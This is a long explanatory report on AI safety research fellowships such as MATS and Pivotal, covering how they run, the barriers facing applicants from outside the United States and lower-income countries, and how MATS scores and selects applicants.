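# AI safety research-training programmes for early-career researchers outside the United States, and the barriers to joining them

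## What AI safety research-training programmes are and how they work

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. Some of it is technical, such as finding out whether a language model is deceiving its users, and some of it concerns how governments and companies should manage the technology. An AI safety research-training programme is any organised scheme that teaches people to do this work. The shortest last about a week, and the longest add up to more than a year of supervised research.

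The best-known programmes are fellowships. A fellowship selects a group of people, gives each of them a mentor (an experienced researcher who supervises the work) and usually pays a stipend while they carry out a research project. Participants are called fellows, although some programmes have called them scholars. The best-known fellowships run in Berkeley and London. Both cities are hubs, meaning that many of the field's organisations, jobs and events are there or nearby. The Berkeley hub includes San Francisco, across the bay.

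Most people who could do AI safety research live outside the United States. Whether they can join a programme depends partly on access barriers, meaning anything other than research ability that keeps a person from applying, winning a place or taking it up. An airfare, a visa refusal or never having heard of the programme can be an access barrier.

### From first course to first job

People tend to move through the programmes in order of rising commitment: an introductory course, a bootcamp, a part-time mentored project, a full-time fellowship, an extension of the fellowship, and then a job. Different organisations run most of these stages, and the order is not compulsory. MATS, a large fellowship in Berkeley and London, does not require previous experience in AI safety. Pivotal, a smaller one in London, has taken first-year undergraduates, people with doctorates and experienced professionals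 who never went to university.

An introductory course consists mainly of reading and discussion. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people for careers in AI safety, offers such courses online. ML4Good (2026), which runs bootcamps, lists "a BlueDot or University course" among the first steps it hopes applicants have taken. The early rounds of MATS included a similar phase. SERI, the Stanford group that then ran the fellowship, planned four weeks of online reading and group discussion at about ten hours a week. BlueDot also helps people towards the later stages. BlueDot Impact's *Inside Pivotal* advertised a Zoom session with Pivotal's co-director on what makes a strong fellowship applicant.

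A bootcamp is a full-time course lasting a few days. ML4Good scheduled four for September and October 2026, one in the UK and three in France. At each one, about 20 people live and study together for eight days. The technical track is for people who already have some technical background, and the other track covers governance and strategy. ML4Good looks for participants from in or near each camp's region, so its European camps are mostly for Europeans. When it announced these camps, it expected to add one in East Asia.

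The next step up is a part-time project with a mentor. The Cambridge AI Safety Hub, a local organisation in the UK, runs Mentorship for Alignment Researchers (MARS), in which participants start a project during an in-person "sprint week" and finish it remotely. The Hub scheduled the fifth round's sprint week for mid-July 2026 in Oxford, and told students in the United States that it would fly participants over and that the remote work would run through September (Cambridge AI Safety Hub, 2026). Earlier rounds met in Cambridge. For the summer 2025 round, the Hub put the workload at 8 to 15 hours a week or more, which a person can combine with a degree or a job.

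Participants in a full-time fellowship have to stop whatever else they are doing for two or three months. The rest of this section describes two such fellowships, MATS and Pivotal, in detail. Another is the *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. Fellows work in London from 18 January to 9 April 2027 on a project of their own choice, alongside a seminar series.

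After the fellowship, some fellows receive an extension, which is further funded time to finish their research. At MATS this lasts 6 or 12 months, in an office or remotely. The next stage is a job or something similar, such as a doctorate or a grant for independent work. Naci Cankaya went through several of these stages, taking a master's degree in physics at RWTH Aachen University in Germany and doing mentored research at MATS and at SPAR, another mentorship programme. MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security* now lists Cankaya at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation in Berkeley.

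### Inside MATS

MATS (Machine Alignment Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) is an independent non-profit. By mid-2026, 631 researchers had taken part in its programme. The next round, Winter 2027, runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. Participants commit to 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, in person in Berkeley or London, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Applications closed on 6 September 2026, and offers go out in early to mid-November.

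MATS divides its research into seven broad tracks: Empirical, Theory, Strategy & Forecasting, Policy & Governance, Systems Security, Founder & Field-Building, and Biosecurity. Each track contains several streams, which are research agendas led by one or more mentors. Applicants first apply to tracks, and those who progress then apply to as many streams within them as they like. At the end, each stream's mentors rank the applicants, the applicants rank the streams, and MATS uses both rankings to make each successful applicant a single offer.

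MATS admits each applicant to a particular mentor's stream, and compares this to applying to PhD supervisors. A strong applicant whose interests suit none of the mentors may well be rejected. MATS decides case by case whether a fellow can work remotely, giving the most weight to the mentor's preference. For someone who cannot travel, the choice of mentor may therefore matter as much as the quality of the application.

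Fellows' experience can vary considerably between streams. MATS's *Summer 2026* describes how individual mentors work in a round of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. In a stream on agent foundations (the mathematical and philosophical study of what it means for a system to have goals and act on them), each fellow has a one-hour individual meeting with the mentor and a two-hour group meeting every week, and the fellow and mentor aim to settle on a topic by the second week. In a stream that builds tests for defensive cybersecurity, the mentors assign the research direction and the fellow decides how to pursue it. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center, a small non-profit in Berkeley, work in its offices. Two or three hours a week with a mentor is not unusual there, and a typical fellow spends about a quarter of the time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

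The largest of these arrangements is the "megastream", in which many mentors share one application. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, opens it with a pitch session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, the non-profit Redwood Research and other organisations propose projects. Fellows have about a week to try projects before submitting their preferences. From the second week, whoever pitched a project supervises the fellows working on it.

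Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, runs a trial period before his MATS stream. According to *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), he invited about 32 people to a five-week online phase from 2 February to 6 March for Summer 2026, and only some of them went on to the full fellowship. An online phase lets people far from a hub do research for a mentor before they have to travel, but they must find five weeks for it with no assurance of a place in the fellowship.

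MATS tells fellows to expect at least one hour a week with their mentor, plus more frequent contact on Slack. Much of the remaining support comes from research managers, staff who meet most fellows and mentors weekly. They help fellows decide what to do when a project stalls, comment on research plans and track progress. Some also coach fellows on productivity or job applications. MATS introduced this support in the winter of 2022–23. It said it kept the role separate from mentoring because mentors evaluate fellows, so a struggling fellow may prefer not to tell their mentor, whereas a research manager can help without having to evaluate the fellow.

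Fellows have two formal milestones. Midway through, they hand in a research plan. For the Autumn 2026 round, MATS wants the plan to set out the threat the project addresses, how the work would reduce it and what the fellow will produce. At the end, fellows present their results to members of the wider AI safety community at a symposium. The Summer 2025 symposium, on 22 August, had ten short talks and a poster session covering every fellow's project, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*. Between the milestones, fellows have seminars and workshops, and they share an office, meals and housing.

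Twelve weeks is a short time to start and finish a piece of research. Many fellows in the early 2024 round felt they had only begun to build momentum by the end of the main programme, which then lasted ten weeks, and MATS found that this was their main reason for wanting an extension. To get one, a fellow needs a strong project and the mentor's endorsement, and reviewers also assess the two milestones without knowing whose they are. About 80% of applicants are accepted, and MATS separately reports that about 75% of all fellows continue. If both figures describe the same rounds, more than nine in ten fellows apply, so the extension is in effect the second half of the programme for most fellows. MATS estimates that it accounts for around 60% of the total time fellows spend there.

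MATS's *Program Manager* (2026) reports that recent extension cohorts have had 70 to 80 people. Fellows work from the London and Berkeley offices or remotely from other cities. MATS now arranges the funding, but in 2024 fellows had to win a grant from an outside funder before they could start. Of the 36 who did so that spring, almost half worked remotely, mostly for visa and personal reasons.

### Pivotal and MARS beside MATS

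Pivotal's fellowship has the same parts on a smaller scale. Its most recent summer round ran for nine weeks, from 29 June to 28 August 2026, at the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), an office that several AI safety groups share. Each of the roughly 25 fellows had a weekly one-to-one meeting with an outside mentor and weekly support from a research manager. MATS's Summer 2026 round had almost five times as many fellows. Pivotal also offers extensions of up to six months, and it accepted about 90% of extension applications in the previous cohort.

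The two fellowships match fellows with mentors somewhat differently. Pivotal used to choose its fellows first and then look for mentors. It now publishes a list of mentors, and applicants apply to one or more of them (Pivotal, 2025). It made the change so that each project would be properly defined from the start by someone who already knew which questions were worth asking. MATS also fills places mentor by mentor, but it first sorts applicants by track and lets them rank the streams. Both programmes require applicants to know enough about the field to choose sensibly among researchers they have probably never met.

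MARS participants still work with a mentor on a research project, but they spend only a week together in person. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 4.0 Participant Application* scheduled the fourth round from December 2025 to February 2026, also with an intensive week in Cambridge. The fifth round offered more than 20 projects, several of them for mathematicians. For someone with a job, a family or a degree to finish, MARS is a much smaller sacrifice than three months in California, but it still requires a trip to the UK and gives participants far less time to get to know one another.

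### How the programmes began

AI Safety Camp, an early programme, began when the researcher Linda Linsefors went to a conference in London in November 2017 to look for people to work with. The volunteers she found there and online organised a camp in Las Palmas, on the Spanish island of Gran Canaria, which ran from 12 to 22 April 2018, according to AI Safety Camp's *AISC 1*. About 20 people attended in five teams, after roughly six weeks of preparation online, and the whole event cost €11,572. The camp had no teachers. Teams could write to senior researchers for advice, but many replied slowly. A second camp followed in Prague that October. MATS began as a small pilot run by the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) in the winter of 2021–22, with one researcher, Evan Hubinger, supervising everybody. SERI's *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* describes participants taking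 an existing piece of research and explaining and extending it. The first full-scale round came in summer 2022, with 31 fellows and seven mentors, and consisted of five weeks online and eight in Berkeley, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*. By spring 2024 London was the usual base for extensions, but MATS's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gave Berkeley as the only site for the main programme of January to March 2026. In Summer 2026 some fellows with British mentors could work from the London office, which *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* also describes as a fallback for people who could not get a US visa. The Autumn 2026 round, which began on 28 September, is based in both cities, and with it MATS moved to three rounds a year. Most MATS fellows to date have worked in Berkeley.

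### What fellows gain besides instruction

These programmes offer more than teaching, which makes distance a greater barrier. A person in Lagos or Lima can read the same papers as a person in Berkeley and follow many of the same tutorials, but the benefits of working near other people are harder to get remotely.

Fellows can get a reference from their mentor, who after three months knows how they think, how quickly they work and how they react when an experiment fails. MATS reported that mentors in its winter 2023–24 round assessed 56 fellows and thought 41% could get a job offer from the safety team of an AI laboratory. This is a forecast, and the mentors may have been biased towards their own students. Many mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or the UK government's AI Security Institute, all of which have hired people from MATS, so a fellow's recommendation may come from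 inside the organisation that is hiring.

Fellows also meet future collaborators. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, says Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". He explains that founders need to know and trust each other, and that the fellowship let them watch one another work before committing. Jay Bailey went home to Australia after the programme and won funding for a project with someone he had met during it. According to MATS, alumni say connections with other fellows made the most difference to them years afterwards.

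MATS reports that its fellows have produced more than 220 research papers since late 2021, and that by the end of an extension a fellow typically has at least one at a major machine-learning conference. A paper is evidence that a hiring committee in San Francisco can check, so it is probably most useful to people whose university or employer means little to that committee.

The last benefit is contact with potential employers. In the megastream, a fellow may spend the summer on a project that a researcher at Anthropic wanted done. A fellow at the Alignment Research Center works in its office every day. During the 2024 extension, MATS took the London group to Google DeepMind's offices, where they could discuss their work with its safety researchers. Each of these contacts gives fellows a chance to become known to employers, though none is a job interview.

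The value of all this is less certain than the alumni quotations suggest, because MATS chose them for a page that recruits applicants. In MATS's own follow-up of the 2024 extension, three of the 18 respondents were unemployed about five months after the programme, and MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company and then done so. The field's job market has grown in the two years since, and by July 2026 MATS was describing posts at such companies as one of the usual next steps, but a fellowship place still does not guarantee a career.

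The same follow-up contains some of the better evidence on why location matters. Between 30% and 50% of the 16 people who filled in the end-of-extension survey raised visa problems or geographic constraints. They mentioned how few opportunities exist outside the San Francisco area and, with India as the example, the lack of local research communities and remote jobs. The sample is tiny, but everyone in it had already won a place at MATS and then an extension, and some still reported these barriers at the end. People who never get a place face the same barriers without the mentor, paper or friends they might have gained from the programme.

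### Which countries count as lower-income

MATS accepts all nationalities, and about half its fellows are international. That category would include fellows from both Germany and Ghana, so the figure doesn't show whether MATS reaches people in poorer countries.

The World Bank's classification offers a way to separate them. It sorts economies by gross national income per person, which is the total income a country's residents earn in a year divided by the population. On the list for the Bank's 2026 financial year, based on incomes in 2024, World Bank drew the lines as follows:

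| Class | Income per person | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Low income | $1,135 or less | Uganda, Rwanda, Mozambique |
| Lower-middle income | $1,136 to $4,495 | Kenya, India, Nigeria |
| Upper-middle income | $4,496 to $13,935 | Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia |
| High income | more than $13,935 | Australia, Chile, United Kingdom |

Here, a lower-income country is one in any of the World Bank's three classes below high-income, which together held 129 economies. The Bank revises its classifications every July. In the 2026 revision, Viet Nam, Sri Lanka, Jordan, the Philippines and Micronesia moved up to upper-middle-income, and Togo moved from low-income to lower-middle-income, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). All six still count as lower-income countries under this definition.

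The term "lower-income" covers countries as different as China, Brazil and Burundi but excludes Chile, Uruguay and Panama, so it does not simply mean Africa, Asia and Latin America. Our World in Data's *How does the World Bank classify countries by income?* points out that the classes are based on national averages and do not show how income is distributed within a country. A software engineer at a foreign bank in Nairobi, for example, may have more savings than a student in Sydney who pays rent from a part-time job.

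With that caution, consider two equally able graduates, one in Sydney and one in Nairobi. Both live far from Berkeley and London and share the barriers that come from distance. Each would have to leave a job or course for 12 weeks, and is much less likely than someone in Berkeley to meet a mentor at a talk or hear about a vacancy over lunch. As foreigners, both need permission to enter the United States. When the fellowship ends, both may go home to a city with few employers in the field.

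Cost is a bigger barrier for a Kenyan applicant than for an Australian one. Some bootcamps charge nothing for teaching, food or lodging but leave participants to pay for travel. If the flight costs $1,500, that is a third of average annual income in a country at the top of the lower-middle-income band, and a third or more for the average Kenyan. In a high-income country it is at most 11%, and for the average Australian much less. The same problem arises with a laptop, a paid subscription to an AI model, or the months of unpaid study that often come before a successful application. However, a full-time fellowship's stipend buys more in Nairobi than in Sydney, if the fellow can spend it there. Visa rules also treat Australians and Kenyans differently.

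Time zones, however, favour Nairobi over Sydney. Nairobi is two or three hours ahead of London, so a fellow there could work remotely with a British mentor through most of an ordinary day. Sydney is nine to eleven hours ahead, so a weekly meeting would fall in the evening or very early morning for one of them.

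## What applicants need before they apply: information, preparation, English and contacts

The graduates in Sydney and Nairobi will have to think about airfares and visas only if their applications win them places. Four access barriers can stop them before that. They may never hear that the field exists. They may lack training, or the computing power to practise with. They have to write in English, in a style of argument particular to the field. And they may know nobody who could comment on a draft or give them a reference.

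A former editor's 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum describes how such barriers combine. The forum is a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can, many of them through AI safety. The editor worked in Russian-language media for fifteen years before turning to AI safety, speaks English as a second language and now lives in the United States. According to the essay, the usual routes into the field suit people who are young, academic, English-speaking and free to relocate or work unpaid. Mid-career people from elsewhere tend to lack several of these advantages at once. The editor's main claim is that the resulting barriers reinforce one another, so removing just one isn't enough to let someone in. Some barriers are also easier than others to overcome alone. People with an unfamiliar degree or job history can partly make up for it with a public project that shows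 what they can do, but a lack of contacts or money is much harder to fix without help.

The author presents this as personal experience and does not claim to speak for the whole group. Other sources provide evidence on each barrier, though little of it is directly about fellowship applicants.

### Hearing that the field exists

Anthonio Oladimeji lives in Ibadan, Nigeria, and helps run courses on AI safety and governance for researchers, policymakers and practitioners. In *The AI safety conversation is missing 1.4 billion people* (2026), he reports that most participants had never come across the subject in these terms, and that they ask why nobody had introduced them to it. He thought that about ten people at most were doing AI safety work in Africa. A reader replied with a list of African groups, including one he had not heard of, and he concluded that the work exists but is not visible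 enough. Since even a course organiser did not know of one of these groups, a computer science student in the same city could easily be unaware of all of them.

*Building Capacity for Artificial Intelligence in Africa* (Aryee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) collected 156 survey responses from students and working people in Ghana, Rwanda, Namibia, Kenya and Zambia. Nearly half said they were unaware of available programmes, discussions or forums. The questions were about AI training in general, of which AI safety is a small part, so awareness of safety fellowships is probably lower still.

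Ghana supplied 57.8% of the responses, while about eight respondents came from Kenya and about six from Zambia, too few to support any conclusion about either country. Recruitment was online, through university networks, which probably left out many of the people with the worst internet connections and the least information. The true figure for young people in these countries could therefore be well above half.

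### Training and computing power

A programme open to newcomers may still expect some technical knowledge. Sydney AI Safety, which runs a fellowship in Australia, discourages applications from people who don't know the basics of machine learning. Its examples include vector spaces, the difference between training and test data, and gradient descent (adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors). It expects this knowledge even of governance fellows, although it may make an exception for someone who convinces it that they will catch up before the fellowship starts.

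A student with time and a decent internet connection can learn all of this from free online material. A university course would make it easier, but many universities cannot offer a good one. According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), institutions in poorer parts of the world have expanded their AI teaching, but many lack advanced computing, up-to-date curricula and specialist staff.

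The students in the African survey had little practical experience. On a scale from 0 to 4, they averaged 1.43 for involvement in AI coursework or research and 0.98 for participation in AI activities, both of which Aryee and colleagues interpret as "occasionally". About half of all respondents said that fees, certificates or materials cost too much, and over a third cited unreliable or expensive internet. When asked what would make AI education more effective, 76% chose internships and industry partnerships, 69% better computing and laboratory facilities, 68% financial aid, 67% hands-on projects and 63% mentorship. A fellowship provides most of these things, but applicants who have already had some of them are likely to look stronger.

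Computing power matters because much technical safety research consists of running experiments on language models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) cites a 2024 United Nations Development Programme figure that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has enough computing power. Companies also price access to their models in dollars, so a fall in the local currency makes the same experiment more expensive. Models tend to cost more per unit of useful output in languages with little training data. A student in Kano testing a model's behaviour in Hausa could therefore pay more than a student in Berkeley testing it in English.

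Many people without a laboratory use Google Colab, which runs code on Google's machines. *Beyond Automation* (2025) describes universities with limited funding, even in advanced economies, relying on Colab and running into scarce processors, timeouts and session limits. A long training run may have to start again if the session ends before it finishes.

Some useful safety work needs little computing power or labelled data. *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (2026) sets out a research plan for students and early-career researchers who have little of either. It covers safety failures in text that mixes languages, such as Hindi and English, and ways to steer a model without retraining all of it. Bilingual students have an advantage over most people in Berkeley in studying mixed-language text. Such a project may not help them get a fellowship, though, because a mentor would have to want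 that kind of work.

It is also uncertain how much extra computing would help by itself. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) finds it unclear whether investment in AI infrastructure in lower-income countries would increase talent or go unused for lack of skilled people. That fits the claim that barriers interlock, but the report discusses whole countries. An individual applicant who already knows what experiment to run may need only a modest amount of computing credit.

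### English and the field's style of argument

The former editor also objects to how readers in AI safety judge writing style. People in AI safety are expected to state their assumptions, say how confident they are in each claim and publish work that others can check. The editor values these habits but thinks that readers mistake them for good reasoning in general. Someone who learned to show authority by drawing many sources together, with few hedges, may seem to think less clearly. Unfamiliar phrasing carried over from another language can have the same effect.

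This is plausible, and it would matter wherever programmes ask for short essays or look at applicants' public writing. But it is hard to check. The author gives no example of an application that failed for this reason, and a reviewer who finds an argument vague may simply be right. In a fair test, reviewers would assess the same argument written in several styles, without knowing where the writers came from.

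Language models now offer non-native speakers a cheap way to improve their English, but the field's discussion sites restrict how they can use it. LessWrong, a site where researchers often publish AI safety work, has told first-time writers that they may not use any AI text output in their submissions. Established users could use it if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the post. In *Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, a user describes asking a language model to review the grammar and phrasing of a post, which moderators then removed as "LLM-generated". The user argues that a native speaker's poor post can get through because it sounds human, even when a non-native speaker's good one may not. The site defends its rules on the grounds that moderators receive many poor AI-assisted essays and have to filter them somehow.

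The Effective Altruism Forum is more permissive than LessWrong. Under a policy updated in July 2026, it runs each post through AI-detection software and labels those that score high enough as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written (EA Forum, 2026). Its recommended uses of AI include a non-native speaker asking a model to point out grammatical mistakes and then correcting them. The former editor used Claude to help translate the essay about non-English-speaking entrants, and said so at the top. LessWrong's rule for first-time writers would have barred a newcomer from posting it in that form.

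These rules do not apply to fellowship applications, but they matter to applicants because a public post is one of the few ways someone without contacts can show researchers how they think and perhaps get a reply.

People who do not work in English at all face a barrier much earlier. In *Epistemic exclusion of the Hausa language in AI safety* (2026), Hadiya Usman, who works in public health in northern Nigeria, describes translating a school poster about AI safety into Hausa. The language has more than 60 million native speakers, but Usman needed a whole sentence for "deepfake" and found no equivalent for "prompt", the instruction a person gives an AI system. Without a word for "prompt", later ideas such as prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a model reads) were also harder to explain. A Nigerian graduate applying to MATS will have studied in English and can use the English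 words. The missing vocabulary is more likely to affect whether a fourteen-year-old who reads the poster becomes interested in AI safety.

### Feedback, references and contacts

The former editor considers a lack of contacts the hardest barrier for individuals to overcome. Much of what a newcomer needs to know is shared informally, such as who might read a draft, which organisations are credible and which project needs help. The important conferences are mostly in the United States and Britain. Remote tickets usually give access to the talks, which are often the easiest part to find afterwards, but not to the conversations between them.

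Ordinary career advice assumes that applicants already have some of these connections. *Tips for cracking the AI safety technical interview* suggests finding researchers at the organisation through university alumni networks or a friend of a friend on LinkedIn, and asking for 15 minutes of their time. Alumni networks are of little use to graduates of a university that has never sent anyone into the field. The advice also assumes that researchers reply far more readily to people who have reached an interview than to people who want help getting past the first screening. Outsiders therefore have the least help at the first screening, where most applications fail.

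Applicants also need contacts who can give references, though these need not be in AI safety. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, the blogger yeedrag (2025) lists two referees: a manager from a red-teaming internship at an insurance company (red teaming means trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses), and a professor with whom yeedrag had written a conference paper on another subject. Someone far from a hub could find similar referees if a local company or university offers research experience.

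Distance causes trouble even in rich countries where English is the main language. In 2024 an organiser in Australia interviewed 35 people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to, and then surveyed 37, of whom 17 already had a role in the field. Respondents rated how far each barrier limited them, from 0 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). These are some of the average ratings:

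| Barrier | All 37 | Technical (21) | Governance (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few local, well-paid jobs | 3.11 | 2.81 | 3.46 |
| Lack of mentorship | 3.03 | 3.30 | 2.62 |
| Unsure how much they need to learn | 2.72 | 2.55 | 3.08 |
| Too little good local training | 2.49 | 2.33 | 2.77 |
| Weak local networks | 2.33 | 2.15 | 2.54 |
| Financial limitations | 2.24 | 1.90 | 2.92 |
| Lack of good feedback | 2.08 | 2.50 | 1.23 |

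The first column also includes three people who work on building the field. Even the highest ratings are only about "moderately". Technical people mainly wanted a mentor, while governance people were more worried about jobs and money. Difficulty keeping up with opportunities averaged only 1.97, which is unsurprising, since anyone who answered a survey about AI safety careers had already found the field. Of the 36 people who answered a question about loneliness, 26 said they felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes while pursuing an AI safety career.

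Australia's government has since announced an AI Safety Institute and begun hiring Australian citizens, with most applications due by 18 January 2026. *Join the Founding Team*, a call for applicants from the Australian policy charity Good Ancestors, described the country's supply of trained candidates as "much thinner" than those in the United States and Britain. The charity had also polled 139 professionals with relevant expertise in late 2025. Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026) reports that 67.9% said strong international connections would attract them, or people like them, to a job at the institute, more than chose any other attraction. Even people with established expertise in a rich country, then, saw better links abroad as a good reason to take a job. The poll concerned only one employer and cannot show whether the barriers of 2024 have grown or shrunk.

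### An application from South Africa

Boyd Kane was a well-prepared applicant, with a master's degree in computer science and robotics, experience writing software for satellites and several internships with Amazon's cloud business in Cape Town. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* (2026), Kane describes deciding around July 2025 to move into technical safety research and applying to all seven fellowships then open. Several still rejected Kane before MATS offered a place in mid-November. Kane resigned the following Monday and gave six weeks' notice on the flat.

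The rejection letters tended to contain praise but no usable explanation. Kane suggests that programmes write a letter of recommendation for the best people they turn away, naming specific strengths and weaknesses, which those people could show to other programmes. This would give applicants without contacts feedback and something like a reference. Writing the letters would take staff time, and Kane thinks other programmes would adopt the idea only if large ones such as MATS went first. Others have taken up part of the idea. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, updated in September 2026, offers template letters that point people to other opportunities and ways to improve.

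Time was another problem. Several programmes set deadlines on the same weekend, and applicants who spend 20 minutes reading about each of ten or more mentors need at least three hours before they answer any questions. Kane argues that short or unclear timetables favour people with plenty of free time over the best candidates, and asks for two weekends between an invitation and its deadline, which would most help people with full-time jobs.

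Kane also had technical problems with the tests. During one three-hour assessment, the monitoring software did not work over Kane's Wi-Fi, so Kane used mobile data. Another session ended partway through without explanation, and Kane could prove to the programme what had happened only with a private screen recording. Kane blames bad software, which could cause the same problems in London. But an applicant who could not afford three hours of video over mobile data would have been unable to continue. Over a third of respondents in the African survey considered internet access a significant barrier.

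Kane also wants programmes to publish more about the people they have accepted, such as their education and technical background, because candidates who believe they have no chance do not apply. Most people in South Africa would have to guess at these details, whereas someone in Berkeley can ask a former fellow.

The account is limited as evidence about access because it comes from someone who got in. Kane had strong technical experience and writes fluent English, and South Africa has a higher average income than Kenya or Nigeria. Many of the complaints would be familiar to a British applicant. The case shows that a person can get into MATS from South Africa, but not how many people with similar ability gave up earlier.

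### How far the barriers interlock

Much of the former editor's argument also applies to students in lower-income countries. A student in Accra may be as young and flexible as the person the programmes seem designed for, and probably has fewer dependants and no mortgage. Many students have time to learn, although those who support relatives or pay their own fees may have to give up income to do it. Language and contacts are still barriers, and may be even greater ones for a student, who has had fewer years to meet managers and colleagues willing to vouch for them. Credentials are a smaller problem, since nobody expects a 21-year-old to have a long career, and a student can do a good public project as readily as an editor can, if it needs little computing.

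Students can sometimes make contacts through a project, so the claim that individuals cannot repair a lack of contacts seems too strong for them. A stranger who comments on the work more than once may eventually become a referee. The former editor's own advice is to produce one credible piece of work and then use it to seek feedback and paid tasks, which is a way of making contacts. This is slow and depends on somebody replying. Programmes could speed it up by arranging feedback or remote mentoring, as some regional and online schemes try to do.

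The published figures don't show how many barriers each person faces, so it is unclear whether removing one would be enough. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of writing on the field's workforce up to late April, found many gaps and often only outdated or unreliable sources. The African survey covers several barriers but reports each one separately. About half of its respondents had trouble paying for courses, and nearly half did not know of any programmes. If these are largely the same people, scholarships would achieve little without publicity. If they are mostly different people, either measure alone would help many of them.

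## How applicants are selected

MATS says in *How to get into MATS* that it makes offers to about 4–7% of applicants. According to a member of its team, the rate fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. The 2025 rate is about 7% if only people who completed every stage are counted as applicants.

Far more detail exists for the summer 2026 round, but it comes from an unsigned website, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), dated 10 May 2026. It contains 31 analyses of applicant data from five rounds, and its author was evidently advising on the design of the next round. MATS's own page for the summer round confirms the round's size and that evaluation had several stages, but doesn't give the number of applicants or the scoring formula. A language model probably did some of the website's analysis, because the technical notes cite a CLAUDE.md file, which holds users' instructions for Anthropic's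 coding assistant. The website's tables are more reliable than its written conclusions, which contradict them in several places.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

Each MATS stream largely reviewed its own applicants until the summer 2026 round, when MATS centralised the early stages. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation and chose from five research tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard. Language models then graded the remaining applications against fixed lists of criteria, and MATS filled most of the places in the next stage by score. People who reached that stage applied to particular streams, whose mentors tested or interviewed some of them and ranked the ones they wanted.

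*How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives these totals:

| Point reached | People | Share of all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached the mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Had a test, interview or ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% |
| Had a ranking from at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

The other 63 people with a ranking went on a waiting list. The final rate of 5.7% is in the middle of the range that MATS publishes, which is some reason to trust the data. *Stream–applicant matching* reports that 108 people eventually accepted and that 66 of them joined one of their three favourite streams.

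The figures in the middle of the table are less certain. The number of applicants who reached the mentors is about 600 in the website's overview, 804 in the table above, and 1,059 in the analysis of matching. Side routes that let some people through despite low scores may explain part of the difference. By any of these counts, more than half of all applicants never reached a mentor, mostly because of scores given by a language model. An applicant without contacts therefore depends almost entirely on the written application.

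MATS has since changed the stages. In the autumn 2026 round, applicants who passed the first form took standardised assessments for certain tracks before applying to streams and ranking them. For Winter 2027, MATS collects the details of two referees on the first form and then runs central evaluations. The summer formula therefore describes only one round, and MATS may no longer use it.

### How the score treats experience in other fields

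Most applicants to the summer round, 1,683 of them, chose the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI models. MATS gave each of them a composite score:

composite = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine-learning engineering made up 50% of the technical part, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. According to *Are the composite weights right?*, MATS chose these weights by judgement rather than from data.

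MATS multiplied each applicant's research-skills score by a number that depended on how closely their experience matched the streams they wanted, then added the result to the other parts of their score. The multiplier was 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose three applicants each score 80 out of 100 on every attribute. (The real composite ran from 0 to 4, but the proportions are the same.)

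| Experience | Research skills | Technical and soft skills | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.50 × 80 × 1.0 = 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Adjacent | 0.50 × 80 × 0.85 = 34 | 40 | 74 |
| Distant | 0.50 × 80 × 0.60 = 24 | 40 | 64 |

The applicant with distant experience loses 16 points. To draw level with the first applicant, that person would need 100 on every attribute.

A loss of that size could easily decide the outcome. Almost everyone in the top fifth of composite scores reached the mentors, but only 58% of the next fifth did, and 31% of the middle fifth, according to *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*

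A graduate in Accra might have had only one chance to do supervised research, on a project to detect crop disease from photographs. A graduate in Berkeley with the same research ability might have spent that year helping at a safety laboratory. The rubric could give both the same mark for research skills, but the multiplier would then reduce only the Accra graduate's mark. The reduction would apply whether that graduate preferred to work on crop disease or had no safety group to join.

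The discount is sensible because a fellow has about three months, and one who already knows the methods can start sooner. Applicants can also avoid it without moving abroad, because the published description does not limit relevant experience to work done in a research group. MATS recommends self-directed projects and mentored programmes such as SPAR. A student who replicates a published safety experiment at home might move from "distant" to "adjacent" or "direct". But this takes unpaid time and some computing power, and the student first has to know how much relevance matters.

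### What the score predicts

The website's main measure of how well its scores perform is AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom a stream ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no stream ranked. Scores no better than a coin toss would have an AUC of 0.5, and perfect scores would have an AUC of 1.

The composite's AUC was 0.82 across all empirical-track applicants, but 0.68 among the 791 who applied to streams. Part of this drop is due to range restriction, in which a score seems to lose predictive power because only people with similar scores remain to compare. If a university admitted only people with very high entrance marks, those marks might be poor predictors of which students later got the best degrees, even if the exam had been good at separating those students from the people it kept out.

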